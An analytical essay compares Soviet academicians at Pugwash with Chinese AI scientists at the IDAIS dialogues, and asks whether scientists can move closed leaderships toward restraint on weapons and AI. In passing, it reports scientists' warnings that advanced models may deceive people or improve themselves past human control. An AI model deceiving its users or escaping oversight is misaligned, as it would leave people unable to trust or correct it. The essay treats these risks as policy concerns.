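# Chinese AI scientists and Soviet academicians: how far scientists could influence closed leaderships on weapons and AI

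## The scientists, their governments and the meetings where they met foreign colleagues

During the Cold War, Soviet physicists met American and British colleagues at private conferences on nuclear weapons. Some of them passed what they had heard to the party leadership, which made decisions about those weapons in secret. Since 2023, a group of Chinese computer scientists and policy scholars has been meeting Western colleagues in much the same way to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They sign joint statements with researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning. Several of the Chinese participants also advise their government.

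People who hope that scientists can help China and the United States cooperate on AI often point to the older case. The AI scientists have done so themselves. In a statement from Beijing in March 2024, which IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reproduces, they wrote that coordination among scientists and governments had helped to avert thermonuclear catastrophe. (IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is the series of meetings at which they gather.)

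Scholars disagree about whether the Soviet case is a success story. Drawing on Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides, Evangelista concluded in *Unarmed Forces* that cross-border networks of scientists and physicians at times played a crucial part in Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. Many observers had thought their influence negligible. Evangelista also saw a link between a state's internal structure and its openness to such networks, so the comparison with China has to start with who makes the decisions.

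### Who decided in Moscow and who decides in Beijing

In the Soviet Union, the leader of the Communist Party and the Politburo, a committee of the party's most senior officials, made the final decisions on weapons. The party leader also chaired the Defence Council, a smaller body that dealt with military questions in more detail. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2000), the council set the size of the military budget and approved new weapons systems. It also coordinated the Ministry of Defence with the ministries that developed and produced weapons.

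The Military-Industrial Commission, which the party and the government created in December 1957, ranked below the council. It brought together the defence ministry and the arms-producing ministries. According to FAS, its members reviewed proposals for new weapons, asked whether industry could build them, and approved the timetables from research to production. One of the arms-producing ministries, which had the deliberately dull name of Medium Machine Building, designed and made the nuclear warheads.

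Few people took part in defence decisions. In a study of the Defence Council, Jones (1984) reasoned that the armed forces gain influence when only a narrow set of officials is involved. A physicist from outside that circle who had access to the party leader could give him a competent second opinion, which was scarce. But the physicist had no vote and usually could not see the plans he was commenting on.

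In China, the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, led by the party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, sets the broad direction for AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, carries it out through its ministries. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and has an expert committee on AI governance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote the country's first binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) notes that several of these bodies compete to lead on AI governance.

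The armed forces are outside this arrangement. They answer to the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi also chairs, not to the State Council. So a professor who persuades the science ministry or the CAC has persuaded officials who write rules for chatbots but have little or no say over what the military buys. Neither the Standing Committee nor the Central Military Commission publishes its deliberations, so outsiders know very little about how China's leaders choose military AI systems, though they know a good deal about how China regulates civilian AI.

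### The Soviet physicists

An academician is a full member of a national academy of sciences or engineering, elected for life by the existing members. English speakers tend to underrate the title, which in the Soviet Union, as in China today, brought standing with the state as well as with other scientists. Four of the five Soviet figures in this comparison held it.

Lev Artsimovich (1909–1973) worked after the war on separating uranium isotopes for the Soviet bomb. He then ran the country's experiments on controlled nuclear fusion at the Kurchatov Institute, the Moscow laboratory where Igor Kurchatov had directed the bomb project. He also headed the Academy's physics and astronomy division, so he spoke for the discipline as well as his own laboratory.

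Pyotr Kapitsa (1894–1984) was a low-temperature physicist who made his name in Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford. When he visited home in 1934, Stalin refused to let him leave again and built him an institute in Moscow. In 1945 he joined the committee in charge of the atomic project, quarrelled with its chairman, the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria, and withdrew. He lost his institute the following year and got it back only in 1955. He won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1978. He was the furthest of the four academicians from weapons work, and his authority rested on his science and his record of refusal.

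Sergei Kapitsa (1928–2012), Pyotr's son, was an accelerator physicist whom Soviet viewers knew as the presenter of a weekly science programme, *Evident, but Incredible*. The Academy never elected him a member. In the 1980s he appeared on American television to explain the research on "nuclear winter", the climate cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause after a nuclear war.

Mikhail Millionshchikov (1913–1973) studied turbulence and gas flow and became deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute. He held more offices than the others. He was a vice-president of the Academy from 1962 and chaired the parliament of the Russian republic, the largest Soviet republic, from 1967. That parliament had little power, but the post showed that the party trusted him. During the 1960s he led the Soviet group at the Pugwash conferences.

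Evgeny Velikhov (1935–2024), a plasma physicist, took over the fusion programme after Artsimovich's death and was a vice-president of the Academy by the early 1980s. His expertise in high-power lasers gave him unusual authority when President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983 to defend the United States against missiles, partly with lasers in space. That year Velikhov became chairman of the Academy's new Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defence of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat. Sergei Kapitsa was one of his three deputies.

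Artsimovich, Millionshchikov and Velikhov all made their careers at the institute where the Soviet bomb program began. They knew weapons firsthand, so officials could hardly dismiss them as naive. But working there also made them dependent on the state whose decisions they wanted to change.

### The Chinese scientists and policy scholars

The Chinese group is more mixed. It has a theorist of computation, a computer vision specialist, a former executive, a public policy scholar and a retired diplomat.

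Andrew Yao is the best known of them. He was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities, and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In 2004 he moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he founded an undergraduate programme called the Yao Class. Its graduates have started leading AI companies. Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and in June 2026 he was dean of both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

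Yao's prize-winning work was in the theory of computation, and he does not build commercial AI systems, but his group at Tsinghua now works on testing them. At a closed-door meeting in Shanghai in July 2026, he presented the group's progress on automated safety evaluation. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) records that he named three dangers there: misuse, the erosion of human thinking, and loss of control, in which a system acts in ways people can no longer stop or correct.

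Xue Lan, who often appears on lists of "Chinese AI scientists", is a scholar of public policy. According to SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), he took his doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, taught in Washington, and returned to China in 1996. His influence comes from the committees he sits on. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) lists him as director of the national expert committee on AI governance. The University of Hong Kong introduced him at a 2026 conference as a counsellor of the State Council, an advisory post. He was still dean of Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua in the late summer of 2026, when the newsletter Pekingnology discussed his interview with the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*.

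Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, before he became founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. In June 2026 Tsinghua still gave him that title, along with a chair professorship. He has more experience than the other four of how a large technology firm decides what to build.

Gao Wen works on computer vision and multimedia and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to Peking University's *GAO Wen*. Informa's *Wen Gao*, a conference biography from June 2026, lists him as director of Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, chair professor at Peking University and deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In 2021 he and several co-authors wrote about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities across the whole range of human intellectual work. They argued that it might improve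 itself past human control, and that catastrophe would be the default result unless people prepared countermeasures. Sheehan reports that three years later Gao was describing that kind of AI as a distant possibility.

Gao has also lectured the Politburo on AI at one of its study sessions, where an invited expert briefs the party's top leaders on a single subject. Zheng Nanning, another AI researcher, did the same in April 2025, according to the AI safety newsletter *Special Edition*. They are the two scientists with the most direct known access to the top leaders, but neither is on the lists of signatories that IDAIS gives for its first four statements. Signing an international statement may therefore be a poor indicator of influence at home.

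Fu Ying is a career diplomat who rose to vice minister of foreign affairs. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, June 2025) described her as the leader of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held long-running unofficial talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She has no technical background in AI, but as early as 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, including that AI should stay safe and controllable.

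Four of the five work at Tsinghua, which trains much of China's technical elite and has long had foreign partners. Yao, Xue and Fu also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Unlike the Soviet physicists, the five do not come from the laboratory where the dangerous technology began. Companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu build China's leading models, while the posts listed here are in universities, a civilian laboratory and civilian advisory bodies, and none is under the Central Military Commission.

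### Pugwash and IDAIS

Pugwash is a village in Nova Scotia, Canada, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in July 1957. The idea came from a manifesto that Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had issued two years before. In it they asked scientists from East and West to meet as human beings rather than as citizens of one nation or another, as Gardels recounts in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Twenty-two people came to the first conference, including three from the Soviet Union and one from China, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan.

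A standing committee with members from both blocs convened the later conferences, and national groups picked the participants. The Academy of Sciences ran the Soviet group. Scientists attended as individuals, without authority to negotiate for anyone, and the sessions were closed to the press. Each conference usually ended with a short public statement. Much of the work happened in background papers, small workshops on subjects such as the tank armies in Europe, and conversations that participants could report to officials at home. The organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had been its leading organiser.

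IDAIS is younger and smaller. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first dialogue in October 2023. FAR.AI, an American research organisation, ran it with a Berkeley research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Two people who had worked on it then founded the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that now organises the series. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* says the forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024.

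| Dialogue | Date | Partners of the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (held at Ditchley Park) | 31 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| London | 2026 (Tsinghua reported it on 3 June) | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

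Each dialogue lasts a few days and produces a consensus statement. The organisers publish the statements in full with the signatories' names, and the first four are available in English and Chinese. Nineteen people signed the first and thirty-two signed the fourth. Most are academics, but the group is broader than at the early Pugwash conferences. The chief executive of Zhipu signed in Beijing. Xue, Fu and a researcher at the American company Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Two of the Shanghai signatories came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry.

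The organisers also arrange meetings with people in power. In both Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists agreed a text and then presented it to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing responded with enthusiasm. Its account establishes that senior officials listened, but it is weaker evidence of their enthusiasm, because IDAIS does not name them or give their ranks and, as an organiser, has reason to describe the meeting favourably.

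Pugwash participants spoke in private, so historians have had to piece together what they said from memoirs and archives, but the same archives sometimes show what Soviet leaders did with it. Anyone can read the IDAIS statements that Yao or Xue signed, but discussions inside the Chinese leadership remain closed. Silence from Beijing and a phrase in a speech that matches a statement are therefore both weak evidence of whether the scientists persuaded anyone there.

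### Access, adoption and binding restraint

"Influence" can mean anything from a handshake to a treaty, so for the cases that follow it helps to divide it into three steps and examine each separately.

Access means that a scientist's message reaches someone who makes the decision. A letter that reaches the party leader counts, as does a lecture to the Politburo, but a dinner with a vice minister who has no say over the weapon does not. Good evidence for access would be a diary, a memorandum or an official notice of the meeting.

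Adoption means that the leadership repeats the scientist's idea in a speech, a policy document or a negotiating position. The main evidence for it is an official text that resembles what the scientists had proposed and came afterwards. After the Venice dialogue, Zhang Ya-Qin said in FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when they wrote policies and regulations. He is a convener of the meetings, so his claim needs support from the documents themselves. Even if he is right, this takes the case only as far as the second step.

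Binding restraint means that the state gives up something it would otherwise have built, tested or deployed. A government can do this without a treaty, for example by stopping its own test programme without asking for anything in return. Signing a ban on a weapon it never wanted does not count.

An invented example shows how a case can pass the first two steps and fail the third. Suppose that a navy plans to buy 200 underwater drones that can choose and sink ships without orders. An oceanographer believes that they will mistake a ferry for a warship. She meets the president for an hour. Six months later the government publishes a defence paper that promises, in words close to hers, that people will always control weapons at sea. The navy then buys all 200 drones on the original schedule, with the original software, and says that an officer controls them by switching them on. She had access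 and the government adopted her idea, but it gave up no weapon or capability.

If the navy had cancelled half the order, the case would have reached the third step, but the reason for the cancellation would still be in question. The drones might have kept failing their trials, or the treasury might have wanted the money back. Leaders seldom give up a weapon for a single reason, and they may find it convenient to credit a scientist for a decision they made to save money. The most useful evidence is therefore what the state was planning before the scientists spoke, such as a budget, a production order or a schedule of tests.

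## Three views of what scientists can do inside a closed leadership

Scholars and analysts disagree about how often scientists in a closed system win binding restraint, and about why. Some think one-party rule can give a few well-placed scientists more influence than they would have in a democracy. Others think leaders decide on weapons for their own reasons, then use scientists to justify the decision or advertise it abroad. A third view is that Moscow and Beijing shouldn't be compared at all, because Soviet physicists built the bomb for the state, while companies build the most advanced AI.

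### Closed rule can amplify scientists

In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), an article that preceded his book, Evangelista argued that central control in a secretive dictatorship sometimes helped scientists with foreign friends and unwelcome opinions, even though such a state seems like the worst place for them.

Political scientists call a state "strong" when power is concentrated at the top and groups outside government have little means of pressuring it. Scientists in such a state have very few ways to reach decision-makers. The Soviet Union had no independent parliament to lobby and no free press to write for, so most people with ideas about weapons policy never reached anyone who could act on them. But a physicist who persuaded the party leader faced few further obstacles. No legislature could block the change, and generals who lost the argument could complain inside the system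 but not to voters or newspapers.

American scientists, by contrast, could testify before Congress and publish what they liked, but so could the weapons laboratories, and a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

When the Soviet system opened, civilians at first gained influence. Lambeth (1990), in *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?*, described how they eroded the monopoly of the Defence Ministry and the General Staff after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. From 1989, contested elections and a freer press let disarmament advocates campaign more openly than ever. The other half of the paradox is that, as Evangelista found, they became less effective at turning their ideas into policy. Their opponents could now organise too, and the leader could no longer count on the ministries to obey him.

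The opening benefited at least one cause. Mass protest in Kazakhstan helped close the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site, at Semipalatinsk, in 1991.

Evangelista argues that scientists can influence a closed leadership only when the leader is willing to listen and the timing is good. He took the idea of a policy entrepreneur from research on domestic politics. A policy entrepreneur keeps pushing a proposal until a "window of opportunity" opens, such as a change of leader or the obvious failure of an old policy. For the book, he compared issues on which scientists with foreign contacts were active with issues on which they were not. He also compared issues with and without a window of opportunity. He included cases in which Soviet policy did not become more moderate, since a list of successes alone could not have shown that the scientists caused them.

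The theory of epistemic communities offers one reason a leader would listen to scientists. Peter Haas, a political scientist, set it out in 1992 in the journal *International Organization*. He used the term for a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values about what policy should achieve, beliefs about what causes the problem, ways of testing claims, and a desire to turn their knowledge into policy. The shared tests set them apart from an ordinary pressure group. For example, physicists who agree on what a seismograph can detect can settle some of their disputes by measurement.

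Haas thought such networks matter most when leaders are uncertain. A leader who does not know whether a missile shield would work, or how his rival would respond to it, cannot tell whether building one is in his interest. Experts who explain the likely consequences also shape what he wants. If those experts later get government posts, their ideas can outlast the leader who first adopted them.

Emanuel Adler applied the theory to nuclear arms control in the same issue of the journal. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so officials relied on theory rather than experience. From the late 1950s, a group of American strategists and scientists developed the idea that hostile powers could make deterrence more stable by agreeing to limit certain weapons, without trusting each other or disarming. They persuaded their own government first. Soviet scientists picked up the reasoning at Pugwash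 and similar meetings.

In *Ideas do not float freely*, Risse-Kappen (1994) traced a later idea, "common security", along much the same route. It held that neither side could be safe unless the other felt safe too. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, brought it to an international commission of elder statesmen led from 1980 by Olof Palme, the former Swedish prime minister. The Soviet member was Georgii Arbatov, head of the Moscow institute that studied the United States and Canada. The commission published its report in 1982, and in February 1986 Gorbachev declared that security between the two powers could only be mutual. Few claims of influence on Soviet policy have such a complete chain of evidence, although the main figures were politicians and policy analysts, not physicists.

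Singer and colleagues describe a similar process in China, where academics often carry policy ideas to officials. They also use the term "policy entrepreneurs", for a group that includes Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI ethics and safety. When Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted a counterpart, and several institutions competed for the role. CnAISDA brought existing institutions together in a network, so the government did not have to choose among them.

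Singer and colleagues also cite company pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers pledged to write safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry then produced a domestic version. Seventeen Chinese companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues conclude that foreign ideas about safety can spread in China without a treaty when they suit the national interest.

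They are more cautious about whether the top leaders listened. They think a speech by Xi in the spring of 2025 suggests that the group may be influencing him. But they also judge that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a part in international discussions, and they found that the network had not yet produced substantial safety policy at home.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, is more hopeful. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists that MIRI believes show a Chinese desire to coordinate. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition" among countries. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in July 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.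 Among the scientists, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Zeng warned that a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants.

The officials and the scientists sound alike, but MIRI offers no evidence that one group persuaded the other, and the ambassador spoke three months before the first IDAIS meeting. MIRI also has a stake in showing that Beijing would cooperate, because an international halt would be impossible without China. A collection of promising signals also leaves out the discouraging ones.

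### Leaders decide for their own reasons

Many American conservatives attribute Soviet arms control to economic pressure rather than to the influence of physicists. In their account, Reagan's military build-up and planned space-based missile defences confronted Moscow with a contest it could not afford, and Gorbachev made concessions because his country was going broke. On this view, scientists can be useful to a leader without changing his mind. They supply technical reasons for a retreat he has to make anyway, and foreigners may trust a famous physicist more than a foreign ministry spokesman.

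Timing is the best argument for this account. Soviet physicists had been meeting American colleagues since 1957, and the Soviet arsenal grew for most of the next three decades. If the same people made similar arguments but got results only occasionally before 1985 and much faster afterwards, something other than the scientists must have changed.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), two American scholars of international relations, gave more weight to Soviet economic decline than to Reagan himself. They complained that scholars had built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy, but only a few bare accounts of the economic pressure on Moscow. They listed Evangelista's book among the work on ideas. The case for ideas may look strong because nobody has worked out the economic explanation in the same detail.

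Risse-Kappen had already given a partial answer. He accepted that Western pressure and Soviet weakness created a demand for new ideas, but argued that they could not explain which ideas Moscow chose. At least three Western approaches were available: Reagan's "peace through strength", NATO's mixture of deterrence and negotiation, and common security. Gorbachev chose common security, while Soviet conservatives drew the opposite conclusion from the same American build-up. The argument is persuasive about the content of the new policy, but it leaves open whether Gorbachev would have looked for one if the economy had been healthy.

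Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take a harsher view of Chinese motives in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that Beijing wants international rules on AI because it intends to break them while American courts make American companies obey. They also argue that Beijing knows it is behind in advanced models and chips, and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite the Soviet Union's poor record of complying with arms control treaties, though they do not mention that it signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then violated it with a huge secret programme. If they are right, the signatures of Yao and Xue help Beijing promote a policy it does not intend to follow, whatever the two men believe.

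Dodge and Hochberg infer these intentions mainly from China's conduct under trade agreements and from its position in the technology race. They offer no evidence from inside the Chinese government.

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another American think tank, argues in SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that China's leaders do worry about AI, but worry most about losing control of society. Her best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

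Other parts of the government are pushing for speed. China's "AI+" initiative aims for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Lee finds that a smaller community in China studies loss of control, but it has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a foreign scientist who hears a leader endorse AI *anquan* may think of runaway machines, while a censor thinks of forbidden political content. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

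Details of CnAISDA's presentation fit her argument. Singer and colleagues noticed that "safety" comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese one, and thought this might be a way to stress safety abroad and development at home. In an interview published by China Media Project, a specialist observed that China's leaders had shifted from treating AI governance mainly as a way to manage public opinion to treating it as a matter of national power and geopolitical position.

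But a leader's own reasons can come from scientists. Chan (2026) gives the example of global warming in *How China became climate-pilled*. For years Beijing resisted binding limits on emissions, and some Chinese commentators called climate policy a Western plot to hold the country back. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying what warming would do to China. In 2006 they published a report that concluded it already threatened the food supply. Chan dates the turning point in the leadership's attitude to the late 2000s.

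If he is right, a Chinese assessment of the danger to China may influence the country's leaders more than a declaration with foreign signatures. The parallel is imperfect, though, because clean energy also promised China new industries and less dependence on imported oil, and it is hard to think of a similar reward for stopping work on an AI model.

### Companies build AI, and the state built the bomb

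A Soviet leader could stop nuclear tests with an order because the state owned the bombs, the test sites and the laboratories. But private firms train China's leading AI models, and some publish their models for anyone to download. No later order can recall those copies. So a Chinese scientist may need to do more than persuade the leader.

The best material for this objection is in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* (2026), although the paper is about official talks rather than academicians. It describes AI as the first technology of its importance that governments neither developed nor incubated. It also says AI is unlikely to have a "Trinity moment", an event, like the first nuclear explosion in July 1945, that makes the danger plain to both sides.

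Asia Society's main idea is an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know most about testing advanced models often lack political or regulatory power, and the officials who have that power cannot test the models. In China, the planning commission, which handles investment and infrastructure, now shares responsibility for AI with the CAC and the science and industry ministries. The foreign ministry negotiates abroad, but it lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the others, and it depends heavily on outside experts, including Xue's institute at Tsinghua. No Chinese body both specialises in the risks of the most advanced models and has authority over all the areas they affect.

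CnAISDA does not close the gap. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not, and none of its leading figures has formal authority to negotiate. Asia Society also sees no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with AI companies as their American counterparts do. The United States has a similar problem, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models through voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release.

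Even if Xi came to believe everything Yao says about deception and loss of control, someone would still have to decide which models are too dangerous, test for dangerous abilities, and make a dozen competing companies comply. Asia Society warns that leaders who endorse a goal without agencies that can do this work get little more than a channel for talks.

Soviet physicists also had expertise without authority. Their advantage was that the leader they advised could carry out a decision through existing institutions. The comparison depends on whether Xi can do the same through companies.

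He may be able to, since the CAC already clears generative AI services through a registration system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report that the Singapore paper carried, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. China may therefore still be a strong state in Evangelista's sense, even where companies own the technology. Unfortunately for the scientists, a leader who is sure he can always shut AI down has less reason to fear losing control of it.

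### What would tell the views apart

On 17 July 2026, Xi called for better measures against loss of control in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the speech among China specialists, one contributor identified this as Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. Each of the three views can explain the speech, but a historian should expect to find different surrounding evidence under each.

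| Evidence | If closed rule amplifies scientists | If leaders use scientists | If AI is too different from the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The leader changes his position soon after scientists gain access to him | The change follows a summit, a setback or a budget crisis | The leader may change his position, but companies carry on as before |
| Wording | Official texts contain the scientists' particular concepts and remedies | Official texts contain broad phrases that suit diplomacy or party control | The concepts appear, but no agency has the duty and skill to apply them |
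| Cost to the state | The state cancels or delays something it had planned | The state gives up nothing it wanted, or only what it could no longer afford | The leader wants a limit, but nobody can define or enforce it |
| Private records | A scientist's memorandum comes before a changed order | The decision comes before the consultation | Orders stall between ministries and companies |

The timing of this speech does little to show whether scientists or diplomacy prompted its new language. Xi gave it a year after the Shanghai dialogue, where IDAIS scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials, and two months after he and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to open talks on AI. Chinese interest in the subject is also older than both events. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces writing on advanced AI by Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at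 Peking University, back to 2015.

Shared wording is better evidence of influence when the phrase is unusual. At its launch in February 2025, CnAISDA presented a document that called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human existence. Xi's 2026 speech called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The overlap may reflect influence, but Chinese officials also use those terms for floods and epidemics, and Xi's passage has no thresholds. The DigiChina contributor noticed that Xi distinguished between risks inherent in AI and secondary ones, which may show concern about how the models themselves behave. But the contributor found it unclear whether China's leaders share the safety researchers' worry about alignment, which is whether an AI system's goals match its builders' goals.

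Even a distinctive phrase may not have come from a scientist. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. Many of the sources summarised the safety arguments credibly and with some urgency. An official in Beijing could have read about loss of control in a news summary without speaking to Yao.

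Scientists' influence is harder to explain away when the state gives up something. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 without waiting for the Americans, his military lost tests it wanted. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would include China. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", Lee reports. Beijing was meanwhile releasing an updated framework on AI risks, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), so it had accepted the language of AI risk while refusing to slow down.

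That is roughly what Lee would expect. It is harder for Dodge and Hochberg to explain, because a government that is behind and wants its rivals to slow down while it cheats should have welcomed Amodei's plan. They could answer that Beijing only wants rules it has drafted itself. But if their theory would be confirmed whether China accepted or rejected the plan, it cannot explain much.

The episode is consistent with Evangelista's argument, which allows for long periods in which scientists change nothing before a leader suddenly acts. Beijing may also have refused because the plan came from an American company. Beijing's language has since grown stronger. In November 2026 an article in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article did not call for a slowdown, and that some readers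 may take it as the journal's own opinion.

Private records would be the best evidence, but they are scarce even for the Soviet Union. Evangelista said in a March 1994 conversation that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). They contain letters from January 1960 in which the Academy of Sciences proposed to the party's Central Committee that a delegation be sent to a Pugwash meeting in Geneva. The letters show that the party controlled such contacts, but not what the leader thought of the scientists' advice. Interviews and memoirs help, though people tend to emphasize their own importance in them. Because China's records are closed, the main evidence there has to be decisions in which its leaders gave up something they valued.

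### Questions for each case

Evangelista's argument depends on scientists having at least a narrow route to the leader. In China the foreign ministry may be a poor route, even though it uses outside experts. The CAC looks better because Cai Qi, who runs Xi's office, also sits on the party commission above it, and Asia Society expects warnings from that side of the government to reach the top quickly. But a route is not enough, because a leader who wants scientists only for show will also meet them.

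The next question is whether any decision changed. Cancelled tests or a delayed model would be much stronger evidence of scientists' influence than a new paragraph in a framework.

It matters a great deal whether the change reached the armed forces. Asia Society describes a separate channel in which local teams watch for commercial breakthroughs and pass them to military users. Lee finds little sign that anyone argues for restraint in published military doctrine. If Chinese scientists influenced the rules for chatbots but not for weapons, then closed rule increased their influence only where the leadership had less to lose.

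The final question is whether the scientists could disagree with the leadership. Haas's theory assumes that experts tell leaders something the leaders do not already believe. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet of that debate to "control, not consent". If scientists can say in public only what the party permits, they will appear to agree with the leaders whichever side persuaded the other. It would be much better evidence of influence if a scientist had opposed a decision before the leader reversed it.

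## How scientists reached the leaders in Moscow and Beijing

Soviet scientists could write to the party leader, work for him in the weapons programme, or send papers up through the Academy of Sciences and the party's staff. Chinese scientists have similar routes, and they can also lecture the Politburo. In both countries it is usually easier to find out that a message reached the leader than what he thought of it.

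### Pyotr Kapitsa's letters

Between 1934 and 1983 Pyotr Kapitsa wrote more than 300 letters to Soviet leaders, including about 50 to Stalin and about 25 to Khrushchev. He wrote about laboratory equipment, the production of liquid oxygen, the low standing of scientists and the arrest of colleagues. Stalin rarely replied, so Kapitsa had to judge from events whether his letters were being read.

In February 1937 the secret police arrested the theoretical physicist Vladimir Fock. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin, and the police released Fock within days. When they arrested Lev Landau, a future Nobel laureate, in April 1938, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin the same day, but Landau stayed in prison for a year. Kapitsa then told the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he needed Landau's help to explain what he had found in liquid helium, and he gave Beria a written guarantee of Landau's good behaviour. Landau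 came home in April 1939. The state lost nothing by granting Kapitsa's request, and it regained a brilliant physicist.

In August 1945 Pyotr Kapitsa joined the Special Committee, which ran the atomic project under Beria, and by October he was asking Stalin to let him leave it. On 25 November he wrote to Stalin again. He argued that Soviet scientists should look for their own cheaper way to a bomb instead of following the Americans step by step, and that officials should treat scientists as leaders of the work. He compared Beria to a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score, and asked Stalin to show Beria the letter.

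Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee on 21 December, less than four weeks later. According to an unconfirmed story that reached Kapitsa through a general, Beria wanted to arrest him, and Stalin answered that he would dismiss Kapitsa but Beria must not touch him.

In his letters of 1945, Kapitsa objected to Beria and to the plan for building the bomb, and he offered a different plan for building it. The letters do not support his admirers' later claim that he withdrew because he morally refused to build the weapon.

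In April 1946 Stalin sent Kapitsa a rare reply, saying that he had received all his letters, found much in them instructive, and hoped to meet him some day to talk about them. They never met. In August Stalin signed a decree that removed Kapitsa from his institute and from the oxygen industry, officially because his oxygen plants had performed badly. Kapitsa moved to his country house and built a laboratory there. In 1950, still willing to offer ideas for defence, he wrote to Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's deputies, about an energy beam that might destroy incoming bombs. The Academy gave his home laboratory official support in August 1953, after Stalin had died and Beria had been arrested. Kapitsa's letters had kept him in the leaders' minds, but he got his institute back only after the leadership changed, in January 1955.

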